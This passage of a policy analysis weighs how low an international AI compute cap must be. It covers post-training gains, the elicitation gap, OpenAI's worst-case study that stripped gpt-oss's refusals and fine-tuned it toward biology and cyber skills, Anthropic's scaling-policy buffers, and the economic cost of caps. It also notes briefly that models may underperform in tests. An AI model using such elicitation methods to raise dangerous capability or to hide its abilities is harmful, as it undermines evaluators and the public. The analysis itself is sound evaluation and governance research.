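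Results over many attempts are very sensitive to rare successes, which helps explain why the studies conflict. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in N tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries on average has a 64% chance of solving it within 1,024 tries. If training doubles that success rate, the chance rises to 87%, and if training cuts the rate to a tenth, the chance drops to about 10%. Training could therefore expand or shrink the set of problems a model can solve within a fixed number of tries by only changing how often it uses approaches it already has.

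Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies Qwen used before and after training, sampling 16 answers per question from each version. The trained model used fewer strategies per question, 2.7 on average against 3.2. But in 12.7% of its answers, it used a strategy that did not appear in any of the base model's 16. In one programming problem, all the base model's answers compared every pair of items, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a much faster search. Sixteen samples are too few to show that the base model could never have found the faster search.

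Shen and colleagues saw a similar mixture in their chess models. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning strengthened good moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it brought out correct moves that had been almost absent, but also reinforced some wrong ones.

Returns to post-training are well established to flatten for a given combination of model, data and method. The claim that the base model alone determines where they flatten is still a conjecture, and experiments by Khatri and colleagues count against it. They raised the ceiling of one 8-billion-parameter model from 52% to 61% by using more precise arithmetic in its last layer. Letting the model write longer answers during training also raised the ceiling. Shen and colleagues add that the curve levels off only after very long training, so most of their runs were too short to locate a ceiling. A treaty should not rely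 on a ceiling estimated from today's methods, because a violator may have a better method and nobody outside the companies has seen where the curve levels off at frontier scale.

### Whether the gains spread beyond the trained tasks

When Epoch compared reasoning models with their predecessors across its full collection of tests, only about 10% of the tests showed essentially no improvement, and scores on most of the rest rose by more than five percentage points. The exceptions included guessing where a photograph was taken and writing fiction.

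This probably overstates how broad the gains are. Most tests have short, checkable answers, and reasoning training works best on such tasks. The companies may also have trained on many subjects, in which case improvement on many tests is weak evidence that skill in one subject spreads to another. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that the three measures showing a speed-up since 2024 are concentrated in programming and maths, and warns that harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much.

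Cheng and colleagues ran the more direct experiment, because they controlled what their models had trained on. Maths training improved maths in both Qwen and Gemma, but on many other subjects the same training made one model better and the other worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but not every other subject. The researchers propose that training favours strategies that worked on the training problems. This would help on tasks that need the same strategies and hurt on tasks that need strategies that have become rarer. The results fit this account, though the models are small by current standards and trained for only 200 steps.

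Fine-tuning both models on 40,000 worked maths solutions, written by a larger Qwen model, had more side effects than reinforcement learning. Gemma got worse at everything outside maths. Qwen got worse at many tasks but beat both reinforcement learning versions on GPQA. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Qwen was harmed less because the solutions came from a model in its own family.

These losses don't protect a treaty, because a state that wants one dangerous skill will train on that skill directly and won't care if the model gets worse at writing fiction. The main limit would be whether the state could score the model's attempts, so G should be larger for cyberattacks, where a computer can check success, than for biology, where a real test takes laboratory work. This is a reasonable inference from the general pattern, but these studies did not measure either danger. Experiments that deliberately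 fine-tune a model towards harm test this inference more directly. The gap between cyberattacks and biology may also narrow, since Epoch notes that OpenAI developed techniques for harder-to-check tasks while preparing for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

The spread of gains to other skills matters more for post-training that inspectors approve. A company might train a permitted model on ordinary programming and unintentionally make it better at breaking into computers. Inspectors who tested only the skill named in the application would miss this. Because Qwen and Gemma showed opposite results, inspectors also could not safely assume that one model's side effects would recur in another.

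### Whether larger base models gain more

A lower cap would reduce G as well as P if better base models gain more from the same post-training, as the chess experiments suggest. Shen and colleagues tested 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning. A model's error on human games after pretraining was a good predictor of its puzzle score after a given amount of reinforcement learning. The score gained from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute also rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the pretraining data. Their billion-parameter maths model behaved the same way.

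In earlier work, Davidson and colleagues similarly noticed that step-by-step prompting helped large models more and that small models struggled to learn to use tools. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size for reinforcement learning follows a power law in the training compute, though it notes that few earlier studies of such laws exist. Khatri and colleagues found that a much larger model overtook their 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. This supports a larger gain less strongly than it appears to, because the larger model presumably started from a higher score and the two models differed in design.

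G depends on how many points extra pretraining would have added as well as how many post-training adds, so a larger gain in points does not always mean a larger G. As an invented example, suppose each tenfold increase in pretraining adds 20 points on some test, and reinforcement learning adds 20 points to a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP but only 15 to one trained with 10²⁴. Then G is 10 for the larger model and 10^(15/20), or 5.6, for the smaller one. Cutting the cap tenfold, from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP, would lower what a violator could reach from the equivalent of 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining to 5.6 × 10²⁴, an eighteenfold reduction. No published experiment has measured how G changes between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP.

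Distillation, by contrast, can add more to a weak model, which has more to learn from a strong teacher than a model that is nearly as good. Davidson and colleagues describe Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from the explanations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and came to match ChatGPT across a wide range of tasks. They estimated that the gain was equivalent to using about ten times the training compute, while the fine-tuning took 2.5% of the compute of the original training. If a treaty set a low cap but left today's best models running, new models would be much weaker than their possible teachers, so distillation could add more to them than to models trained under a higher cap.

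A low cap may thus shrink the gain from reinforcement learning and increase the gain from distillation, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. Neither effect applies to a violator who starts from an existing model. If the chess results hold at scale, the strongest existing models would gain most from reinforcement learning.

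## Whether the worst case can be measured before a cap is set

No test can measure the upper limit on G that a margin has to allow for. If evaluators spend a month improving a model and then test it, they learn only that it can do at least that well. Someone with more time, better data or a newer technique might raise the score further. Researchers call the difference the elicitation gap, and a margin based only on the evaluators' score leaves it out.

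### Why testers fall short

METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, advises testers to estimate what a model could do after plausible further post-training, instead of scoring it as it stands. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, sets the standard at the effort a motivated bad actor would make. The researchers concede that there will always be some way to raise the score, so the work has no natural stopping point. They considered asking testers to put in more effort than an attacker would, but thought this was probably too conservative. That may be right for a company deciding whether to release a chatbot, but a treaty has to hold against governments. Matching the attacker's effort is then close to the minimum, and few testers could match a government's.

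Some of the gap comes from ordinary limits on time and access. Company testers work towards a release date, and when METR studied GPT-4, it had no access to the weights and could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's service. Testers may also lack the right data. *Safety case template for frontier AI (2024)*, which describes how a developer could argue that its model is unable to do serious harm in cyberattacks, gives the example of a state with a private database of software vulnerabilities. The proposed remedy is to set the alarm at a lower level of capability. A model may also perform below its ability in tests.

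More money and better access would shrink these parts of the gap, but would not reveal techniques that nobody has invented yet. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* proposes testing a system against a stand-in adversary at least as capable as any real one. That becomes difficult once a developer has published the weights, because better post-training or scaffolding can later make the same model far more dangerous, and no test team can match the combined efforts of every machine learning researcher in the world.

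### How scores rise with effort

In an experiment from March 2024, METR tried to measure how much extra effort improves a model's performance. It gave several versions of GPT-4 195 tasks, such as writing programs, repairing servers and answering questions with the help of the web. The base model succeeded on about 5%. After OpenAI's post-training, the model succeeded on 30%, a gain about as large as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. METR then worked on prompts and tools, and trained a second model to choose among possible actions, which raised the success rate to 38%. That last gain was not statistically significant.

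METR tentatively concluded that once a developer has post-trained a model competently, outsiders cannot easily make it dramatically better, but it also expected "substantial headroom to remain". The tasks did not test dangerous abilities, for which OpenAI's training might have left more room to improve, and METR had used only some of the techniques it knew about. Two widely used open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simplest agent when running the same model, so a tester can easily get a low score by accident.

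Six months later OpenAI released o1. Epoch's central estimate is that reasoning training gives a gain equivalent to ten times the training compute, so METR's 8 points were far from the limit. The comparison is loose, since o1 probably came from a newer base model. But it shows that treaty negotiators can learn little about the limit from a flattening curve. The forecasts by Khatri and colleagues held for one fixed method, and a violator could use a different one.

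### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models called gpt-oss. Companies that publish weights had usually reported how often the released version refuses harmful requests, which is a poor guide to the risks of a model that anyone can retrain. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's staff instead acted as attackers. They removed the larger model's tendency to refuse and used the company's best reinforcement learning methods to make it as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. They left out AI research skills, which they thought were far from a dangerous level and unlikely to improve much with fine-tuning.

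| Compared with | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss before the extra training | Much better on many tests, partly because it no longer refused | Slightly better, within the margin of error |
| Open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi) and Alibaba (Qwen) | Generally ahead, often by little | Not compared |
| OpenAI's o3 | One point ahead on one test, behind on the others; about level on outside tests | Behind on every test |
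| Human experts | Ahead on long written answers, behind on finding errors in laboratory protocols | No measured baseline |

Cybersecurity performance barely improved. Every model, including o3, scored zero on simulated computer networks unless it received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach, and OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on these skills. The other methods that Wallace and colleagues tried added no more than four percentage points. Repeated attempts would help, but the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries per problem to solve three-quarters of the hardest competition problems.

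This is the best evidence so far that G in the margin formula can be small when D already includes good post-training. It comes from one team testing one model, though, and the team gave several reasons why it might have fallen short. Its training sets were small, its software tools were basic, and OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data. An attacker who restored such material might gain more than reinforcement learning can provide.

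Wallace and colleagues also assumed an attacker whose computing budget was small by the standards of a treaty, in the millions of dollars. At $2 per chip-hour, $1 million buys 500,000 chip-hours. On H100s running at 30% of full speed, that is about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, five times the limit MIRI proposes for one post-training run. The hidden project in *AI 2040* could do that much computation in an hour.

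OpenAI was deciding whether to release gpt-oss, so some of the comparisons test whether the model would add to the danger from models that anyone could already download. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those rival models for harm, and they acknowledge that this understates what the rivals could do. A treaty negotiator, however, needs to know what the strongest existing models could do after such fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly riskier than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level.

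### What outside reviewers changed

METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's method before the release and made 17 recommendations, nine of which OpenAI said it had adopted. OpenAI had asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. Such a limit is normal for a product launch, but a state preparing to break a treaty could spend years on post-training.

METR paid particular attention to one biology test, which asks for the errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, the level in its safety framework at which a model could give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. But o3 was close to that level and had beaten the expert baseline on all but the protocol test among the four biology tests. The fine-tuned gpt-oss also fell short of the expert baseline on that test. OpenAI's conclusion therefore relied heavily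 on one score, which a better-resourced team might have raised. The distance between the fine-tuned model and High is unknown, so the study cannot show that it was larger than the elicitation gap.

OpenAI later released gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of models fine-tuned from gpt-oss. It did not repeat the worst-case study for them because it had added no biology or cybersecurity data and believed the earlier estimate still applied. A true worst-case estimate should cover any model made from the same weights with modest further training, but if the estimate was only the best result one team managed, each new version could exceed it.

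### Testing before signing

Wallace and colleagues could run their experiment because gpt-oss already existed. Many models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP also exist, so governments considering MIRI's cap could run the same kind of experiment on them before signing. They could ask several teams to improve the same models as much as possible without sharing methods. If one team did much better than the others, that would strongly suggest that further gains were possible. Nobody could run this test for Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, which was still about twice the largest known training run in late 2025. This is a good argument for a cap at a scale companies have already reached. Even then, the tests would cover only today's models, so the margin would still need an allowance for A.

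Evaluators could also measure the elicitation gap in hindsight. They could take a model released two years earlier, apply today's post-training to its original base, and compare the result with the best score anyone achieved at release. Doing this for several generations of models would show how much testers usually missed. But the average would cover only past gains, and one invention on the scale of reasoning training could still produce a larger gain than any on record. Newer training data may also contain answers to the old tests, which would make the measured gap too large.

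Worst-case testing creates a secrecy problem too, because it produces dangerous models and knowledge of how to make them. Wallace and colleagues published only an outline of their procedure and kept the resulting weights private. *Safety case template for frontier AI* calls for independent review and full documentation of the elicitation work, including transcripts of individual runs. If rival governments shared that documentation, a future violator could learn the best available methods. A treaty body might have to publish the scores and share the details only with a few inspectors. Governments that do not trust those inspectors would then have to accept scores they could not check.

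### The buffers companies wrote down

AI companies have faced a smaller version of this problem for years, because they want warning of a dangerous ability before a model has it. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) was unusually specific. It defined AI Safety Levels, each with stricter precautions than the one below. The third, ASL-3, covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and keep running without human help.

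Anthropic measured progress by effective compute, roughly the compute a model would have needed if methods had never improved. This is close to the product P × G × A in the margin formula, except that G would include only gains from Anthropic's own post-training. The company promised to test its models after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. It aimed to set its warning threshold at one-sixth of the level of real concern.

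Most of that sixfold buffer was there to cover the interval between tests. Suppose the dangerous level is D and a model narrowly avoids the alarm at D/6. Anthropic could then scale up fourfold before testing again, which takes the model to

4 × D/6 = D/1.5

Only a factor of 1.5 remains to cover what the testers missed. Anthropic suggested testing more dangerous models at every doubling, which would leave a factor of 3, or widening the buffer to allow for faster post-training progress.

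Under a second allowance, a model would count as ASL-3 if further post-training with the best techniques Anthropic knew could give it the dangerous abilities for less than 1% of the cost of its training. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took a larger share than that, so this allowance would not have covered it. Anthropic admitted in the same document that nobody could put a true upper bound on what a model can do.

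| Version | When Anthropic assesses its models | Allowance for later improvement |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Sixfold buffer, and post-training worth 1% of training cost |
| October 2024 | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of post-training gains | Informal forecasts and unspecified headroom for theft |
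| February 2026 | A Risk Report every three to six months, with updates for much stronger models | No fixed figure |

The October 2024 version dropped both numbers. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that new research can make a specific method outdated, and that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer. Testing every three months had also forced teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) counted post-training gains in calendar time because the company could not measure them directly. It replaced the buffer with a requirement to forecast informally how much further training and elicitation would raise the scores before the next round of tests.

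Anthropic wanted the headroom to cover only theft or modification in the months after testing, using techniques available to a moderately resourced group without large custom infrastructure or confidential information. A treaty violator would have such infrastructure and information.

By February 2026 the company had also lost some confidence in the tests. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in which models had clearly approached a threshold but nobody could establish whether they had passed it. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.

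Anthropic also rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in 2026 because it no longer wanted to bind itself to precautions that its competitors might not take. The new policy calls for a strong argument that a model is safe enough, but doesn't specify in advance which tests will decide this. The policy's changelog up to July 2026 lists no return of a numerical buffer.

Other companies have been less specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)*, a review of such policies, gave one developer 25% for how it accounted for later improvements. The developer had said it might test more often or change its alert level if progress made its safety buffer inadequate, but offered little detail on how it would ensure the buffer was wide enough. The reviewers added that later improvements matter more for reasoning models, because users can often raise these models' scores by using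 more compute on each answer.

### Whether a treaty could borrow them

A sixfold buffer would cover more under a fixed cap than it did at Anthropic. Training would stop growing at the cap, so the parties would not need to reserve a factor of four for the next scale-up and could use the full factor of six for G and A. If D already reflected ordinary post-training and a violator could add only a factor of two, a factor of three would remain for better methods, which would last one year at the historical rate of improvement. If D referred to base models, the reasoning gain alone would exceed the buffer from the start.

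Anthropic could also accept a small buffer because it could act on a bad result. Its 2023 policy allowed pausing training, locking down the weights and deleting them. A treaty body could not do any of this effectively once a model's weights were public.

Companies dropped or avoided precise buffers even though they could test their own models with full access to the weights, and an inspectorate would usually know less than they did. A treaty still needs a number that governments can check, but negotiators should treat any margin based on test results as provisional and err towards a wider one.

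Anthropic's 2024 policy also had a rule that would be easier for a treaty to adopt than a buffer. If the company couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. If a treaty applied this rule to its cap, an inconclusive test would leave the limit unchanged. The rule would already apply to biological risks from models in use, since Anthropic can no longer make a strong case that these risks are low for its own models.

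## What a low cap forgoes

A cap set far below the dangerous level also prohibits models that would have harmed nobody. Scher and colleagues list forgone beneficial capabilities and costs to industry and financial markets among the drawbacks of their treaty, but they don't estimate either. A rough estimate can start with the number of models above each possible cap.

### How many models exceed each level

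Epoch AI maintains a public database of more than 3,700 AI models and estimates the training compute of many of them. The table uses Epoch's mid-2025 counts, except for the 10²⁴ FLOP figure, which comes from Scher and colleagues. The forecasts come from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), which extrapolates from Epoch's data on notable models.

| Training compute | Models by mid-2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 (90% interval) |
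|---|---|---|
| Above 10²³ FLOP | At least 324 | None |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | 50 to 100 | None |
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | 33, and possibly 22 more | 165 (103 to 306) |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 (45 to 148) |

All these numbers are higher by now, but nobody seems to have published a complete count for late 2026. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027, which would put the current number in the twenties. In April 2026 Bertuzzi reported that experts expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months. The row for 10²⁴, the level of MIRI's cap, is the least certain. If the count shrinks by the same factor at each tenfold step, interpolating between the 324 and the 33 gives about 100 models above 10²⁴ in mid-2025, at the top of the range.

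Compute estimates near a threshold are also imprecise. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI infers the compute from test scores, and this method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. DeepSeek-V2 used 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the estimate from its test scores was 4.6 × 10²⁴. A treaty would provide better information about new models, since developers would declare their runs and inspectors would check them.

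The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times MIRI's cap of 10²⁴. That ratio overstates the difference in ability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that testers didn't find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, and some people suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' improvements in training methods. The smaller models probably still used far more compute than the cap allows, since Epoch's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

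### Useful models just above the MIRI line

Many of the models that a 10²⁴ cap would have prevented are ordinary working tools. The table lists several within a factor of ten of the cap, including the biology models ESM3 and Evo 2.

| Model | What it is | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | Open-weight language model | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| ESM3 | Model of proteins | 1.07 × 10²⁴ |
| Evo 2 | Model of DNA | About 2 × 10²⁴ |
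| Qwen-2 | Language model from Alibaba | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open-weight reasoning model | About 4 × 10²⁴ |
| gpt-oss-120B | OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model | About 5 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | Language model from Alibaba | 7.9 × 10²⁴ |

Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B and run it on their own machines, which matters to hospitals, universities and governments that can't send their data to a foreign company. MIRI estimates that 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars, so at the same price a training run the size of R1's would cost about four million. A national laboratory or a mid-sized company could afford that, so the cap would stop them as well as the largest AI companies.

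*The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025), a study of Brazil and Mexico, assumes that training a model that could support a country's own institutions takes at least 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This figure is based on DeepSeek-V3, and better methods will lower it. If it is roughly right, MIRI's cap would leave both countries dependent on models that other countries had already trained.

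### Whether scientific models cross the line

A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would have prevented no biology model publicly known in mid-2025, when Epoch searched for models above that level and found none in biology. The field's best-known success, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, predicts the shapes of proteins and took only a few times 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the level where MIRI would require a report.

A cap of 10²⁴ would have prevented at least two. In *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2025), Hayes, Rao and colleagues report that the largest version of ESM3 used 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They used the ESM3 family to design a fluorescent protein very different from any known one. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe Evo 2 in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2025). It has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The usual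 rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each unit of training data, which gives

6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Evo 2 can help predict whether a mutation in a gene such as BRCA1, which affects the risk of breast cancer, is likely to be harmful.

With both models, it is also hard to keep the benefits and drop the hazards, because a model that helps researchers understand a protein or a genome may also help someone make a dangerous one. The Evo 2 team tried to separate the two by excluding the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data. OpenAI's gpt-oss had similar filtering, yet the version fine-tuned to test the worst case still beat human experts on long written biology answers, a skill that would also help a scientist plan an experiment.

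Filtering training data makes a model only slightly less useful, since few researchers need the missing material. In the safety margin, filtering raises D for biology without changing the cap, but only until someone trains the missing knowledge back in.

### What the world would lose

The most obvious loss is the models that nobody trains. If Kumar and Manning's median forecast is right, about 135 models will pass 10²⁵ FLOP between April 2025 and the end of 2028. A treaty with that cap would block any of them not yet trained when it took effect. The loss would be smaller than the number of blocked models suggests, because rival companies build models that do much the same work, and users would miss the best few far more than the rest.

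The gap between the models the world has and those it could have had would also widen every year. Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year and methods have improved about threefold, so effective compute has grown about 15-fold a year. At that rate, a complete halt of three years would forgo models equivalent to ones trained with about 3,400 times the compute of the last ones allowed. Nobody knows what those models would be worth to users, and the trend might not have lasted that long.

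Permitted models would also improve more slowly, because MIRI would limit each post-training run to 10²³ FLOP. *Thomson* (2026) describes a recent project that this limit would stop. Its developers adapted an existing model for "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country or institution can control itself, by training it further on new material and then applying reinforcement learning. The larger version took about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is less than half of MIRI's cap on new models but more than four times the post-training limit.

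Splitting the work into separate runs wouldn't have kept the project under the cap. Continued pretraining and one stage of reinforcement learning together used 85% of the compute, so the larger of the two must have used at least 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Even the small version used about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP in total. A violator could do the same kind of training for worse purposes, and a compute limit applies equally to both uses.

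Existing models would gradually go out of date as well. They would lack information about recent laws, medical guidance and software, except what search tools or a small post-training run provided. Search tools would help with facts, but probably less with new skills.

The rules that accompany the cap, especially MIRI's ban on research into better training methods, would prevent some research. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research. They expect negligible harm outside AI but concede that the ban may have to be "somewhat broad" within the field.

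That expectation may be too optimistic for the sciences that now depend on AI. ESM3 and Evo 2 apply methods from language modelling to proteins and DNA, so a ban on better ways to train language models would also slow improvements in training protein models. The draft aims to exempt narrow applications, but if a researcher invents a more efficient method for genomes, others could probably try it on text.

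The limit on unmonitored chips would also affect people who aren't doing AI research. A university that kept more than 16 H100-equivalents for climate simulations, for instance, would have to move them into a monitored facility.

Some people would count the lost capability as a benefit. MIRI notes that someone worried about unemployment might want a cap low enough to prevent any model better than today's, because even small improvements could displace many workers. MIRI itself aims only to prevent dangerous models.

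### What reduces the loss

Continued use of existing models reduces the loss from a low cap the most. If a company can still run a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, it loses little when a treaty prevents it from training a new one with 10²⁵. For general work such as writing, programming or answering questions, the difference between a 10²⁴ cap and a 10²⁵ cap might hardly be noticeable at first, because the strongest legal models would have been trained with more compute than either cap allows. The lower cap would matter more to people who can't use those models, perhaps because their owners keep them private or don't serve that country, and to fields where no large model exists yet.

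The chips would also remain useful. Amazon built a data centre for Anthropic in New Carlisle that, according to Epoch, cost about $35 billion and has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At half its peak speed it could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in 48 minutes. Under a low cap, almost all its value would come from running existing models, which Scher and colleagues would allow in monitored facilities. They chose this over destroying the chips partly to preserve safe uses of AI. They also hope that better controls built into the chips will eventually allow more uses with fewer inspections.

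Exemptions could recover part of what is lost by limiting new training. MIRI's draft suggests them for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An exemption for self-driving would be easier to verify, since inspectors could check that the training data consists of driving footage and sensor readings. A model trained only on such data would probably be a poor starting point for a violator who wanted a general AI researcher, though nobody seems to have tested how much post-training could change that.

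Medicine is a harder case. An exemption for models of proteins or genomes wouldn't need to be very large, because the known examples are only slightly above the MIRI cap. Such models are unlikely to automate AI research, so exempting them would hardly affect the danger that most worries the drafters. But the exemption could remove protection against biological weapons, which have their own D, so inspectors would have to test exempt models specifically for biological misuse.

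A general model that advises doctors depends on broad reading and reasoning for its medical skill, so its developer would want to pretrain it much like any other language model. If the treaty body allowed this at 10²⁵ FLOP, the exempt model would become the strongest newly trained model in the world. P in the margin formula would then be 10²⁵ for anyone able to copy its weights, whatever the official cap. A safer exemption would let the developer fine-tune an existing model on medical data beyond the 10²³ limit, but the treaty body would then have to check that the extra training hadn't improved dangerous skills. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that it couldn't assume this, because the same maths training made one model better at other subjects and another worse.

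The scope of the exemptions also affects how much paperwork the cap creates. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP as the most cautious option but warns that it may burden developers unnecessarily. That warning concerns regulation, which gives developers above the threshold extra duties. Under a ban, each project above the cap needs an exemption before it can start, so a slow or secretive approval process could be as damaging as a refusal.

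### Better methods use up the margin

If training methods kept improving, lawful models would become steadily more useful under the same cap, which would reduce the loss without any exemption. Historically, better methods have cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match the original GPT-4 after about 2.8 years of progress. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It came out in March 2023, so a new model at MIRI's cap might already be about as good, even without reasoning training.

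The same improvement would help a violator. In the margin formula, P × G × A measures the most capable model that anyone can build at the cap, and D / (P × G × A) is the remaining margin. If lawful developers and violators have the same methods, anything that doubles P × G × A halves the remaining margin. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, on its own cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2. Under a cap that began 100 times below the dangerous level, another invention of that size would make lawful models much better and leave a margin of about 14.

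The pace of progress in methods also matters. According to Epoch AI, estimates range from 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. Over two years that is a gain of between 3 and 28 times, so nobody could predict how useful capped models would become or how much of the margin would be left.

MIRI's draft tries to hold A at 1 by banning the research, which preserves the margin but gives up the improvement. Treaties that lower the cap whenever methods improve would keep the best new lawful models at about the same level while making them cheaper to train. Countries like Brazil or Mexico might benefit from the lower cost even if frontier models did not improve. A fixed cap with open research benefits users most, but for a limited time.

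An improvement can avoid this trade-off if it helps with useful work much more than with dangerous work. Better medical records, a more reliable connection to a hospital's software, or training on a language that existing models handle poorly would all make a model more useful without giving much help to someone planning a cyberattack. Lower running costs are a less clear case. They would let more people use a model, but they would also let a violator run more copies of it, which matters if the danger comes from thousands of automated researchers working at once. A treaty body that wanted to keep a low cap tolerable could give priority to improvements that mainly help useful work when it approved post-training.

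### Putting a price on it

Nobody seems to have directly estimated what the world would lose from a safety margin, for example if negotiators set a cap at 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 10²⁵. To estimate this, a researcher would need to know how much more useful a model becomes with each tenfold increase in training compute, and how much of that added benefit people could get from existing models. The available estimates cover AI progress as a whole, and they vary enormously because they assume very different kinds of AI.

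In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, a measure of how much an economy produces from given labour and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years. He based this on the tasks AI could plausibly take over and the savings on each, using evidence from the early 2020s. If he was right, a cap would cost the economy little. But much more capable models have appeared since, and he didn't try to estimate the value of AI that could do research.

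Investors have bet on much larger gains. Epoch's median projection is that the largest training cluster will cost about $200 billion by 2030, up from about $3 billion at the start of 2025. Companies wouldn't plan such spending unless they expected large returns. But some of those returns would come from taking customers from each other, and the spending doesn't reflect the benefits to users or the harm to everyone else.

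The strongest argument for speed is that a low cap could forgo cures. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, predicted that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. About 60 million people die each year. If the forgone models would have prevented only 1% of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 600,000 more deaths. Amodei's prediction assumes AI that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and runs in millions of copies, which is close to what MIRI's treaty is meant to prevent. He has a commercial interest in building it.

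Scher and colleagues don't dispute that the benefits could be large, but they argue that a 10% chance of extinction is far above what governments accept elsewhere. In nuclear safety, for example, officials pay for precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. A delayed cure can still arrive, although too late for the people who die in the meantime, but extinction is permanent. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that if all possible future lives count equally, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He also noted that people who care mainly about those alive today have much more reason to want speed.

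The economist Charles Jones modeled the tradeoff between AI's economic gains and its risk of extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his main example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of causing extinction, and society chooses when to stop using it. Another year of AI is worth it as long as the gain, 10% of consumption, exceeds the expected loss, 1% of the value of being alive. Jones assumed that people now value a year of life at about six times their annual consumption. Society should therefore stop when rising wealth has raised this ratio to ten.

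How long society should continue depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption fades. If each doubling of consumption always adds the same amount of wellbeing, society should continue for 40 years, accepting a one in three chance of extinction. If the benefit fades faster, as many economists assume, it should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. When Jones assumed that AI would lengthen lives as well as raise incomes, people in the model accepted much more risk, because they were then weighing lives lost against lives saved.

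Jones's model assumes that a society either uses AI or stops using it, with a constant annual risk. It doesn't include a cap, or existing AI models that people could keep using after a halt. The risk and benefit of an AI model at 10²⁴ FLOP are presumably both lower than at 10²⁷, but the choice of a margin depends on how fast each rises in between.

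## A worked calculation of a cap and its margin

The inequality P × G × A < D gives a cap once D, G and A have values. Nobody knows the right values, so the caps, lifetimes and probabilities below only illustrate how the inequality behaves. D, the dangerous level, is the least certain of the three. Estimates of G, the post-training gain, range from 1 to 100. Researchers have tried hardest to measure A, the gain from better training methods and data, but their estimates of its yearly growth still differ by a factor of twenty.

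### How fast training methods improve

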